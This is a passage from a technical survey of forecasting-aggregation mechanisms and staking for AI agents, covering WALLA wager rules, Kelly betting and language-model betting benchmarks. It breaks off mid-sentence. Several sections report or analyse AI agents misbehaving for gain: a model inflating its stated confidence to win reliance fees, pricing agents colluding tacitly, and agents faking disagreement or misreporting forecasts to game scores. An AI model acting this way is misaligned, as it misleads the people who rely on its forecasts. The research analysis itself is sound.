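The first version, WALLA I, uses the stake-weighted average of the other agents' scores as the baseline. WALLA II instead uses the score of their averaged forecast, as the no-arbitrage mechanism does.

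WALLA I therefore allows the same arbitrage as a weighted-score pool. With half the money on 20% and half on 80%, a newcomer that reports 50% is guaranteed a lead of 0.09, and by staking 0.09 it makes a riskless profit of about 0.004. The cost term limits this arbitrage, since any stake above 0.18 would lose money, but doesn't remove it. WALLA II removes it but gives up normality, the property that an agent never gains when a rival's forecast becomes better according to the agent's own beliefs. Suppose an agent believes 50%, a second reports 100% with a stake of 1, and a third reports 0% with a stake of 2. The stake-weighted average of the other two is 33%. If the second agent moves to 50%, that average falls to 17%, and the first agent's expected advantage rises from 0.03 to 0.11.

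Neither version balances its budget. For scores between 0 and 1, the operator pays out at most 1/(4*c*) in total on one question, however many agents take part. With *c* at ½, the limit is 0.5, and the payout comes very close to it when one agent stakes 1 on a certain and correct forecast while its only rival puts a tiny stake on a certain and wrong one. Doubling *c* halves this limit. It also halves every agent's best stake and expected payout, so the weights in the combined forecast stay the same but the agents have less to gain by getting them right.

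Someone still has to fund the deficit. A natural candidate is the client in *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022). The client, such as a wind-power producer, posts its own forecast and pays a set rate for any improvement on it. Sellers submit forecasts and stakes, and the stakes serve as weights, as in WALLA.

### What the experiments measured

The results so far are mathematical, and they assume risk-neutral agents that choose their best stake. The experiments tested whether models could learn useful stakes. None of the models tried to manipulate the rule.

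Luo and colleagues used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, and two medical models, Aloe and BioMistral. They left the models unchanged and gave each a small "wager network" with two hidden layers. The network takes the model's last-layer hidden state as input and outputs a stake. This hidden state is the list of numbers the model's last layer computes after the model processes the question and any extra text. All the networks learned at the same time, each from its own model's payouts.

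The questions came from five sets. MedMCQA contains medical entrance exam questions, and MMLU covers 57 subjects. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, which the researchers used to test networks trained on MMLU. PubMedQA has yes/no questions about biomedical research, and the researchers could show the relevant abstract to some models and hide it from others. BayesX is a synthetic forecasting set in which the prior probability is 10% or 90% and private evidence often moves the correct probability towards 50%.

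The main comparisons were with stacking and RouteLLM. In stacking, a central network learns the weights from every model's hidden state. RouteLLM is a central router that learns weights from the text of the question, and on PubMedQA the version in the table was also given the abstracts. The table shows accuracy in percent. In the first PubMedQA column, one of four copies of Aloe received the abstract. In the second, one of the four different models received it. The third used the same setup as the second, but another model also received an irrelevant abstract.

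| | PubMedQA, copies | PubMedQA, mixed | PubMedQA, mixed with distraction | MedMCQA | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 71.7 | 76.5 | 74.6 | 76.5 | 85.2 | 87.4 |
| Weights from model confidence | 79.2 | 77.3 | 71.4 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 89.2 |
| RouteLLM | 87.5 | 79.1 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 86.9 | 90.6 |
| Stacking | 87.8 | 84.8 | 84.4 | 82.7 | 87.1 | 90.4 |
| WALLA I | 87.0 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 86.8 | 89.9 |
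| WALLA II | 86.7 | 82.2 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 87.0 | 90.3 |
| Best single model | – | – | – | 79.8 | 87.2 | 90.4 |

WALLA beat equal weights in every setting, by up to 15 points when only one copy had the abstract. The paper says WALLA matches centralized methods. That is fair for the copies of Aloe and for the MMLU and ARC-Challenge results, but on PubMedQA with mixed models it was about three points behind stacking. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, it did no better than Gemma alone.

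BayesX shows a larger gap. With four copies of Gemma, one of them informed, the combined forecast missed the right probability by an average of 8.7 percentage points under WALLA I, 6.5 under stacking and 33.0 under equal weights. With twelve copies, the figures were 24.0, 7.9 and 40.8. The informed copy always had the largest stake, but the other eleven copies' small stakes added up. Judging from the equal-weight results, the informed copy had only about 40% of the total weight, when in theory it should have had nearly all.

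One likely reason for excess stakes is the training target. Each network learned to predict the stake that would have been best in hindsight, which is zero whenever the model fell behind. Suppose a model leads by 0.3 half the time and trails by 0.3 the other half. Its expected advantage is zero, so it should stake nothing. But its training targets are 0.3 and 0, so a network that learns to predict their average will stake 0.15 and lose about 0.011 per question. A footnote in the paper acknowledges that this kind of training encourages continued participation.

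The payouts fit this explanation. Any agent can guarantee itself zero by staking nothing, yet all four models lost money on average on MMLU, as did Gemma and BioMistral on MedMCQA. Two of the MMLU losses were small enough to be chance. The operator ran a surplus of about 0.01 per question on MedMCQA and 0.02 on MMLU.

Stakes were positively correlated with models' later leads, but part of that may reflect a fixed preference for the better model. With only Llama and Aloe, the better forecast had the larger stake on just 38% of MMLU questions, compared with 37% if Llama had always had the larger stake. Llama's forecasts were better less often, but by larger margins, so preferring it made sense on average. These results don't show that the networks had learned which questions suited which model, and accuracy was only 0.2 points higher than with equal weights.

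BayesX is synthetic, so these experiments are also weak evidence about forecasting real events, where equal weights may be harder to beat. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that simply averaging ten forecasts did much better than using one, and that minor variations on the average added little. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, combined 15 models on 254 prediction-market questions. A simple logistic regression performed about as well as a neural network, and the models remained substantially less accurate than the market.

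### Advantage and usefulness

An agent can have a worse score than its rivals and still improve the combined forecast. Suppose two forecasts equal the true probability plus independent errors, with average squared errors of 0.04 and 0.05. Under WALLA, the second agent expects to be 0.01 behind and stakes nothing, which leaves a squared error of 0.04. Weighting the two forecasts equally would cancel some of the errors and reduce the squared error to 0.0225. So even if every agent stakes perfectly, WALLA can do worse than a plain average. The flawed training target may have helped here by keeping models in the pool that should have staked nothing.

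Paying agents directly for usefulness can give them a reason to misreport. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (Wang, 2026) proposes paying each agent the difference between the combined forecast's performance with and without that agent's report. Honesty is not a dominant strategy under this rule when the operator averages the reports, although Wang says it is. Suppose two agents have equal weight and one reports 60%. If the other believes the probability is 80%, it can move the average to 80% by reporting 100%. WALLA avoids this incentive because it scores each agent's own forecast. Raja and colleagues propose a market that pays both for relative skill and for improving the client's forecast.

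### Agents that don't fit the assumptions

**Risk-averse agents** stake too little, and the shortfall varies between questions. If an agent subtracts λ/2 times the variance of its payout, its best stake becomes *A*/(2*c* + λσ²), where σ is the standard deviation of its lead. With *c* at ½ and λ at 5, an expected advantage of 0.1 leads to a stake of 0.095 when σ is 0.1 but only 0.044 when σ is 0.5. Risk aversion also distorts forecasts. An agent whose forecast is above everyone else's gains most if the event happens, so it can reduce its risk by moving its forecast towards the others. If money is worth 10% less to the agent when the event happens, an agent that believes the probability is 80% does best by reporting about 78%.

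**Agents that value influence** stake too much. If each unit of stake is worth an extra *g* to the agent, its best stake is (*A* + *g*)/(2*c*). With *g* at 0.1 and *c* at ½, an agent that expects to be 0.05 behind still stakes 0.05. The models' average stakes in the experiments were between 0.03 and 0.16, so a distortion of this size could hide the agent's expected advantage, and it would lower the agent's expected payout by only 0.005 per question. Raising *c* doesn't help, because it shrinks the contributions of *A* and *g* by the same factor. The operator would have to scale up the whole payout, which would also increase its possible deficit.

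This worry has experimental support. In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), a language model played an agent that earned a fee whenever a user relied on it. The model had access to its true chance of success on each task, yet reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. On real maths questions, the same incentive raised its overconfidence from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. The fee didn't depend on accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would trade influence against a payout like WALLA's. An agent with an interest in the decision based on its forecast may also lie about the probability itself. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) addresses this problem by compensating experts for that interest.

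**Colluding agents** can make the operator pay them by faking disagreement. If two agents both believe 90% and report it, neither has an advantage and both earn nothing. But if one reports 0% with a tiny stake, the other can stake 0.81 on its honest forecast and expect a payout of about 0.33, which they can share. Both baselines allow this, since they are identical when there is only one other agent. The combined forecast stays close to 90%, so the operator might notice only the payout. Other agents with large stakes would remove most of the gain, but agents that agree with the majority have little reason to stake much.

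An agent can also profit by opening several accounts, because splitting a stake equally across ten accounts cuts its cost to a tenth. Suppose the agent's expected advantage under WALLA I is 0.1 and the others stake 0.3 in total. With one account, it stakes 0.1, expects a payout of 0.005 and has 25% of the weight. With ten accounts, its best total stake is about 0.29, which more than doubles its expected payout and gives it 49% of the weight. The weighted-score mechanism doesn't have this weakness.

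Neyman and Roughgarden also use a leave-one-out baseline in their rule against collusion. Each of *m* experts receives its own quadratic score minus (*m* − 1)² times the score of the others' average forecast, plus a term that depends only on that average. No coalition can then gain under every outcome, though one may still gain in expectation. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) gives a mechanism that prevents gains in expectation too. Neyman and Roughgarden's rule has no stakes, so it doesn't determine how an operator should weight the forecasts. Forecasters might also collude without an explicit agreement. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that language models acting as pricing agents have arrived at above-competitive prices without being told to collude.

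**Agents that are wrong about their advantage** reveal the advantage they believe they have. As in a weighted-score pool, agents with immutable beliefs expect to gain more the further their beliefs are from the others'. If two such agents report 60% and a third reports 99%, the third gets about 45% of the weight, whether or not it has any information.

Language models misjudge their own abilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about its own success, and in *Blind Spots* (2026) this overconfidence ranged from 13 to 41 percentage points. Among newer models, *rTaste* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra overstated the chances of events in its own research plans, while Claude Fable 5.1 understated them. For WALLA, errors about relative skill matter most. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship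 Obfuscation* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 estimated its win rate against other models at 73% when it was 66%, while weaker models underestimated theirs.

Payouts correct such errors only weakly, because a stake that is off by *e* loses only *ce*². Wager networks learn from results instead of self-assessment, which helps, but only while new questions resemble the old ones. Better-calibrated forecasts help too. When Luo and colleagues calibrated Gemma alone, its average loss on MedMCQA fell from 0.0093 to 0.0045 per question. Calibrating all four models raised WALLA's accuracy there from 81.2% to 82.5%, but also raised the combined forecast's calibration error from 7.6 to 10.6 points.

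## Growth of the bankroll as a score

WALLA makes stakes informative by charging for them. A bankroll that carries over from one bet to the next can do this without a fee, because the agent can't bet again with money it has lost. Many tests of AI agents now use such a bankroll. The agent starts with a fixed sum and chooses its own stakes, and the evaluator looks at what is left at the end.

### Kelly staking

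Suppose an agent bets repeatedly at even odds on events that each have probability *p*, and always stakes the same share *f* of its bankroll. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. The logarithm of the bankroll therefore grows on average by

*p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

per bet. The derivative is *p*/(1 + *f*) − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which is zero at *f* = 2*p* − 1. Staking this share is called Kelly staking, after John Kelly, who published the idea at Bell Labs in 1956. MacKay credits the original version to Bernoulli.

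If *p* is 0.6, the best stake is 20% of the bankroll, and log wealth grows on average by 0.6 × 0.1823 − 0.4 × 0.2231 = 0.020 per bet. If the agent stakes 40%, the average change is 0.6 × 0.3365 − 0.4 × 0.5108 = −0.002, so the bankroll tends to shrink even though each bet has a positive expected return. The table shows what happens to $100 over 100 such bets.

| Share staked | Growth in log wealth per bet | Median final bankroll | Expected final bankroll |
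|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | $450 | $724 |
| 20% | 0.020 | $749 | $5,050 |
| 40% | −0.002 | $78 | $219,976 |
| 100% | minus infinity | $0 | $8.3 billion |

To maximize its expected money, an agent should stake everything on every bet, since each extra dollar staked adds 20 cents to the expected total. But that expectation comes almost entirely from very unlikely outcomes. After ten all-in bets, the agent has a 0.6% chance of holding 1,024 times its starting bankroll and a 99.4% chance of holding nothing.

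Staking too much is a worse mistake than staking too little. Half the Kelly stake gives about three-quarters of the best growth rate, while double the Kelly stake gives roughly none. An agent that thinks the 60% events have a 70% chance overestimates its edge by a factor of two, so it stakes 40% of its bankroll, double the Kelly stake, and gets almost no growth. Many bettors therefore stake only a half or a quarter of the Kelly amount, which is called fractional Kelly.

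For a contract at price *q*, *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) gives the Kelly share as

(*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*).

The Kelly stake, as a fraction of the bankroll, equals the edge divided by the net odds, so the bet with the largest edge doesn't always get the largest stake. A bet at 10 cents on an event with a 20% chance has an edge of 100% and a Kelly stake of 11%. A bet at 80 cents on an event with a 90% chance has an edge of only 12.5% but a Kelly stake of 50%.

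An evaluator who knows that an agent uses full Kelly staking can infer its belief from its stake. At even odds, a 10% stake means a belief of 55%, and a 90% stake means 95%. Fractional Kelly makes the stake ambiguous, because a 10% stake could come from a full-Kelly agent that believes 55%, a half-Kelly agent that believes 60% or a quarter-Kelly agent that believes 70%. In general, staking a fraction of Kelly is equivalent to staking full Kelly on a forecast that lies that fraction of the way from the market price to the agent's own belief.

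### Growth and the logarithmic score

*A resource theory of gambling* (2025) describes Kelly's original setting as a horse race in which the bettor divides the whole bankroll among all the horses. For a yes/no event, suppose the agent puts a share *p* of its bankroll on "yes" at price *q* and the rest on "no" at price 1 − *q*. The bankroll is multiplied by *p*/*q* if the event happens and by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. Betting the Kelly share on one side and keeping the rest as cash gives the same two results, because equal numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts are equivalent to cash.

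The logarithm of *p*/*q* is ln *p* − ln *q*, which is the agent's logarithmic score minus the market's. The same is true if the event doesn't happen. This holds for every single bet, so over a whole record

ln(final bankroll / starting bankroll) = agent's total log score − market's total log score.

Taking the average under the true probability *t* gives the growth identity. Define the distance from the truth to a forecast *x* as

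*D*(*t*, *x*) = *t* ln(*t*/*x*) + (1 − *t*) ln((1 − *t*)/(1 − *x*)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if *x* = *t* and positive otherwise. The expected growth per bet is then

*D*(*t*, *q*) − *D*(*t*, *p*),

the market's distance from the truth minus the agent's. If the truth is 60%, the price is 50 cents and the agent believes 70%, the market's distance is 0.0201 and the agent's is 0.0226. The bankroll shrinks by about 0.002 per bet, the same figure as for the 40% stake above. Any belief between 50% and about 69% would make it grow.

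The identity explains why growth can rank forecasters correctly when ROI doesn't. In the example from *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, with a truth of 60% and a price of 50 cents, flat stakes favoured the forecaster who said 90% over the more accurate one who said 45%. With Kelly staking, both bankrolls shrink, but the 45% forecaster's log wealth falls by 0.025 per bet on average. The 90% forecaster stakes 80% of its bankroll each time, and its log wealth falls by 0.291 per bet on average.

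### When growth and the score come apart

Log wealth matches the logarithmic score only if the agent can bet on every outcome, or at least on either side of a yes/no question. If it can only buy "yes" contracts, its bankroll doesn't grow when it correctly judges an event to be overpriced.

The odds must also be fair, meaning that the prices of all outcomes add up to one. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) starts from even odds and notes that the result extends to any fair odds, but it fails when the bookmaker adds a margin. With a margin of 5.3%, each side of an evenly matched contest costs 52.65 cents. An agent that correctly believes one side has a 55% chance can expect its log wealth to grow by 0.0011 per bet, compared with 0.0050 at fair odds. If it puts that chance between 47.35% and 52.65%, it shouldn't bet, so its bankroll can't be used to judge those beliefs.

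Finally, the agent must aim to maximize log wealth, and the evaluator must reward it for that. Averaging final bankrolls across runs rewards expected money instead, and the table of 100 bets shows the result. With log wealth, a single ruined run makes an agent's average minus infinity. This is the right incentive for an agent with one bankroll to protect, but it ranks agents poorly if several have each gone broke once, because they all tie.

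### Five models and a football season

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas in practice by having language models bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season, one matchday at a time, with a starting bankroll of £220. The models had match results going back to 1993, detailed player statistics and past odds, and they wrote their own forecasting programs. They could bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or whether a match would have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. The reward after each matchday was the change in log wealth.

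Five models each played the season five times. ROI here is the profit divided by the starting bankroll. Log loss is the negative of the logarithmic score, so a positive figure in the last column means the model forecast worse than the market on the bets it placed.

| Model | Mean ROI | Best run | Worst run | Ruined runs | Average number of bets | Log loss minus market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
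| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 115 | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 202 | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 221 | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 360 | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 178 | +0.080 |

Only 3 of the 25 runs made money, and 6 lost everything. All five models forecast worse than the market on their bets, so by the growth identity, full Kelly staking would have shrunk their bankrolls even at fair odds. For GPT-5.4, a deficit of 0.016 on each of 115 bets adds up to 1.84, which would have cost it about 84% of its bankroll. The same calculation gives a loss of about 96% for Claude. Both lost far less, probably because most of their stakes were small. Claude usually staked between 15% and 25% of the Kelly amount, and GPT-5.4 mostly staked a flat 4% to 8% of its bankroll.

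These figures are rough because they treat the bets as sequential, but an evaluator with the full record could calculate them properly. The difference between the agent's and the market's log scores is the part of the change in log wealth that comes from the forecasts. The rest comes from the agent's staking and the bookmaker's margin.

Claude's first matchday in one run shows how the two kinds of error interact. Its program gave newly promoted Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating the champions, Manchester City, when the odds implied 12.5%. Full Kelly would have staked 32% of the bankroll on Burnley. The program used quarter Kelly, so it staked £17, or about 8%, and lost it. If the odds were right, the full stake would have reduced expected log wealth by 0.186, and the smaller stake reduced it by 0.017. The formula was correct in both cases, but Kelly staking puts the most money where the agent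 disagrees most with the market, which is often where its forecast is wrong. The agent then rebuilt its program to pull its forecasts towards the bookmaker's odds, and it finished the season with close to its starting bankroll.

Many agents didn't stake the way they had planned. Nearly all discussed Kelly staking in their reasoning, but in 9 of the 25 runs they used no principled rule, and in 7 they wrote Kelly code that they never called. In one run, Kimi wrote a correct quarter-Kelly function and then, through a garbled command, put 98% of its remaining bankroll on Burnley against Luton. In another, it overrode its own calculation and staked everything on its last bet.

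A few runs cut their stakes after losing. One Claude run went from 25% to 15% of Kelly after a series of losses. A GPT-5.4 run found that its log loss was 0.974 against the market's 0.971, concluded that it had no edge and bet a penny on 60% of matchdays. The rules required at least one bet per matchday. A Kelly bettor already stakes less money after a loss because its bankroll is smaller. Staking a smaller share of its bankroll as well makes sense if the losses are evidence that its forecasts are worse than it thought, as they were here.

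The three profitable runs are weak evidence of skill. In GPT-5.4's best run, one £8.64 bet at decimal odds of 10 made a profit of £78, slightly more than the run's total gain of £75. In Gemini's best run, it calculated every stake from a fixed £200 instead of its current bankroll, so its winnings never compounded. In Claude's best run, it relied on a program that had returned 9,858% in a test on past data, because the program already had access to the outcomes. Quarter-Kelly stakes, capped at 8%, limited the losses that this false confidence could cause.

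The task was also hard, because the bookmaker's margin was about 5.3%. A human with two years' experience of football modelling made 5.1% on 39 bets, but that person's own model gave a 38% chance of a loss over those bets. All 25 runs used the same season, so they amount to much less than 25 independent tests. The models may also have seen the season's results in training, which should have helped them. However, Grady and colleagues told them to follow rules instead of memory and saw no sign of cheating.

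### Real money on prediction markets

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on six models that each traded on the prediction market Kalshi with $10,000 of real money. They traded for 57 days from January 2026, making decisions every 15 to 45 minutes, and all six lost money. A hard limit stopped each model from putting more than 15% of its account into one market.

| Model | Trades | Settled positions won | Return on starting bankroll |
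|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 30.9% | −16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (checkpoint) | 424 | 51.9% | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48.0% | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41.0% | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 28.8% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15.4% | −30.8% |

Apart from GLM-4.7, the models that won more of their settled positions also lost less money. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of a model's first bet on a market affected results most, followed by its ability to add money to positions that turned out right. Some models won more than 80% of the positions they added to, and others less than 40%. But the researchers didn't score the models' probabilities, so they couldn't separate forecasting from staking as the growth identity allows. Each model had only one account, and 71% to 97% of its settled positions were about the weather.

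Bets on related events can lead to overbetting even when each stake looks sensible. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on February 6, then lost 9% in one session on February 11, when several related positions settled against it. In the earlier example, two 20% stakes on 60% events are fine if the agent makes them one after the other. If the two events always happen together, the agent has in effect staked 40% on one event, and its bankroll will tend to shrink.

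The same models also traded real money on Polymarket, another prediction market, for the last four weeks. Zhang and colleagues report an average return of −1.1% there, against −22.6% on Kalshi. The models could choose from all of Polymarket's markets, so they may have found better bets, or they may just have risked less. One of them made no trades. A return on the starting bankroll can't distinguish these explanations.

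*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) provides a clear example of this problem. It replayed four Kalshi events from January 2026, including trading fees, for a small language model (GPT-4.1 nano) and an agent that traded at random. The language model lost 2.77% of its bankroll, while the random agent lost only 0.13%. The random agent kept more of its money because it traded only 83 contracts, compared with the language model's 2,077. Its loss per contract was slightly higher, at about 6.2 cents compared with 5.3 cents. A simple rule that bought after sharp price falls and sold after sharp rises made 1.67%, nearly all of it on one Bitcoin event.

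### The same forecasts with different stakes

An evaluator can isolate staking skill by keeping the forecasts fixed and changing only the bets. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this by applying five staking rules to the same archive of Polymarket prices and their own trading agent's forecasts. ROI in this table is profit divided by the total staked.

| Rule | Bets | ROI | 95% interval |
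|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast above the price | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| Same bets, stake proportional to the gap between forecast and price | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 if the gap is above 5 points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| $10 on bets that pass the agent's risk checks | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| Quarter Kelly on bets that pass the risk checks | 42 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

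The first two rules led to the same bets and the same total stake, so the 45-point difference between them comes entirely from how that total was divided among the bets. The agent's worst bets were the ones where it disagreed most with the market, as with Claude and Burnley. Its forecasts were poor overall, with a Brier score of 0.329, which is worse than always forecasting 50%.

The last two rules also place the same bets as each other, and here sizing added about 21 points. Kelly staking helped, although staking by the gap did so much harm and both methods stake more when the gap is larger. Two differences may explain this. First, this comparison left out the 16 worst-looking bets, which had lost about 26% at flat stakes. Second, Kelly divides the gap by 1 − *q*, so it stakes more on expensive contracts for the same gap. For a gap of 20 points, the full Kelly stake is 22% of the bankroll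 at a price of 10 cents and 67% at 70 cents. This would have moved money away from long shots, where an overconfident forecaster can easily see a large edge that isn't there.

The positive result is less certain than its interval suggests. Wang and colleagues calculated the interval as if every bet were independent, but some bets were on closely related events, such as different thresholds for the oil price. They also valued bets in unsettled markets at current prices. When they added 90 bets from an earlier version of the agent, the combined 132 bets returned 5.9% at flat stakes, with an interval from −4.5% to +16.1%. There is stronger evidence that bad bet sizing can ruin the returns from a set of forecasts than that this agent's sizing can rescue them.

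Better forecasts can also lead to worse trading. Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *The Losing Winner*, trained a small language model to predict whether Bitcoin would rise, fall or stay about level the next day. The reward was one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The trained model was more accurate than the untrained one but earned a lower return in simulated trading. The reward did not depend on how far the price moved. A trader who gains 1% on the 60% of days when they are right and loses 2% on the other days loses 0.2% a day on average.

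### Results from autumn 2026

Newer models can do well when the task gives them a real edge. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026), agents built forecasting models from disguised futures-market data and staked a virtual $10 on them over four rounds. Each payout was the stake times a score between −1 and 1, and agents could stake their winnings again. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 gained 20.2% on average, those running Kimi K3 gained 11.1%, and those running GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.2%. None beat the platform's benchmark model.

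Bencsik and colleagues also broke these gaps down by cause. Opus beat GPT-5.6 Sol mostly because it built better forecasting models. Its lead over Kimi came in roughly equal parts from better models, better staking and the rounds that Kimi missed.

The set-up tested an unusual staking skill, because practice results were a poor guide to later rounds. In separate runs on the same data, 96% of the agents' models did badly in a practice period, yet 98% made forecasts that correlated positively with the outcome in all four later rounds. An agent that trusted the practice results would have staked too little. If a model scores above zero in every round, even a Kelly bettor should stake everything, because there is no loss to guard against.

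Real trading has no such guarantee, and agents there seem to take too little account of risk. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (T.J., 2026) examined two large groups of trading agents. In the group that traded cryptocurrency futures from June to August 2026, the typical agent held positions worth five times the money behind them, whether prices were calm or volatile. For small price changes with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², a position worth *f* times the bankroll increases log wealth by about *fμ* − *f*²*σ*²/2, which is highest when *f* = *μ*/*σ*². If volatility doubles and the expected return stays the same, the position should shrink to a quarter of its size. One risk setting accounted for 11% of the positions by value but 62% of the forced closures.

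Prediction markets also remain hard to beat. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) collected search results for 150 prediction-market questions that opened in September 2026, then gave every model the same frozen evidence. Every model had a worse Brier score than the market. Switching search engines changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, which was more than the gap between the best and worst models. An agent's bankroll can therefore grow or shrink because of the information it was given, even if its forecasting and staking stay the same.

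## Why an agent that is behind may raise its confidence

A Kelly bettor with a constant edge stakes the same share of its bankroll whether it has just won or lost. But if an agent has to reach a target, finish first or show a profit in most periods, its best stake depends on how it has done so far. An agent that is behind often does best by taking more risk. This may be a rational response to the score, even though it can look like loss chasing.

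### Reaching a target

Suppose an agent has 50 units and passes a test if it reaches 100 before going broke. It bets at even odds and wins each bet with probability 0.47, so on average it loses 6% of what it stakes. It passes 47% of the time if it stakes all 50 units at once, but only about 0.25% of the time if it stakes one unit at a time.

Siegrist derives the general formula for flat stakes in *How to Gamble If You Must*. An agent trying to double its bankroll succeeds with probability 1/(1 + (*q*/*p*)^*x*), where *p* is the chance of winning a bet, *q* is the chance of losing it, and *x* is the number of stakes in its starting bankroll.

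| Stake per bet | Stakes in the starting bankroll | Chance of reaching 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.25% |
| 5 | 10 | 23% |
| 10 | 5 | 35% |
| 25 | 2 | 44% |
| 50 | 1 | 47% |

Small stakes do badly because the agent has to make more bets at unfavourable odds. With one-unit stakes, it makes on average about 829 bets and loses nearly everything before it passes or goes broke. With the single large bet, it loses only 3 units on average.

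Bold play means staking the whole bankroll, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Dubins and Savage proved that when the odds are unfavourable, no strategy has a better chance of reaching the target. An agent with 75 units would stake 25 of them, a third of its bankroll. If it lost, it would stake all of the remaining 50, even though its chance of winning a bet would be no better.

Bold play isn't the only optimal strategy, which makes the stakes even harder to interpret. With 60 units, the agent can stake 40, or it can stake 10 and follow a different plan with the same overall chance of success. An evaluator can't infer the agent's belief from either stake.

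Limiting the stake helps only partly. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972) note in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* that bold play remains optimal when the limit is a half, a third, a quarter or a similar fraction of the target, but not necessarily for other limits. With a limit of 10 units, the agent can therefore pass at most 35% of the time, and it still achieves this by staking the maximum.

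An agent with an edge and plenty of time should instead make small bets. With a 53% chance of winning each bet, it reaches the target 99.75% of the time with one-unit stakes, but only 53% of the time with a single bold bet. So if an agent raises its stakes after losses even when it has an edge and no deadline, an evaluator can conclude that it isn't doing so to reach the target.

The problem returns when the agent has a deadline. Suppose an agent with 50 units wins 60% of its bets and has three bets left to reach 100. Its best first stake is 25 units, or half its bankroll, whereas Kelly staking would risk 20%. If it wins, it should stake a third of its bankroll next, and if it loses, it should stake everything. This plan succeeds 64.8% of the time.

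A pass mark distorts stated confidence in the same way. Suppose an agent passes if its Brier scores on 20 questions average 0.20 or less, which means they total at most 4.00. The agent believes the last event has a 60% chance.

| Total after 19 questions | Chance of passing if it states 60% | A better forecast | Chance of passing with that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.96 | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| 3.70 | 60% | 50% | 100% |
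| 3.60 | 100% | None | – |

The agent in the first row has to exaggerate its confidence. The agent in the second row is slightly ahead and should understate its confidence, since it can lose at most 0.25 on a forecast of 50%. Only the agent with a comfortable lead can safely report its true confidence.

### Finishing first

When only the winner gains, each forecaster tries to beat the others' scores. Suppose two forecasters have one question left and both believe the event has a 70% chance. If both report 70%, they get the same score on it and the leader wins. The trailing forecaster can overtake only by reporting a probability it doesn't believe. The table assumes that the leader reports 70%.

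| Leader's advantage in total Brier score | What the trailing forecaster must state | Chance of overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Above 80% | 70% |
| 0.10 | Below about 62% | 30% |
| 0.30 | Below about 44% | 30% |

A forecaster that is slightly behind should raise its confidence. When it is further behind, even a forecast of 100% wouldn't close the gap if the event happened, so it has to lower its forecast and hope the event doesn't happen. In the first row, exaggerating worsens its expected Brier score by only about 0.01 and raises its chance of winning from zero to 70%.

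The leader also has a reason to misreport. It keeps its lead if it makes the same forecast as its rival, so it gains by guessing the rival's forecast and matching it. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) finds a similar pattern in a model of contests where players can take risky moves or drop out. The follower always takes the risky move, no matter how low its average return. The leader takes it if the return is high, or if the return is moderate and the follower is close to dropping out.

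Forecasters can have these incentives even when they aren't behind. In an example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, by Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks is 20% likely. If it instead states anything above 90%, it wins whenever the event happens, which it thinks is 80% likely.

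Adding forecasters can make it impossible for the best one to win. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes an event with a true probability of 50%, on which three forecasters state 10%, 50% and 90%. The forecaster who states 50% is exactly right but can't win, because one of the others will always be closer to the outcome.

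Competitors do respond to this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict US college basketball results. He later explained that he had modelled his competitors' submissions as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five, the places that earned prizes.

### A lottery for every question

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. When the others' forecasts are fixed, an agent's report determines only which outcomes make it win, and there are a finite number of such sets of outcomes. But the agent can choose from infinitely many reports, so some dishonest reports must do as well as honest ones.

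Their solution is to add chance. On each question, the organizer awards one point by lottery. With *n* agents, agent *i* gets the point with probability

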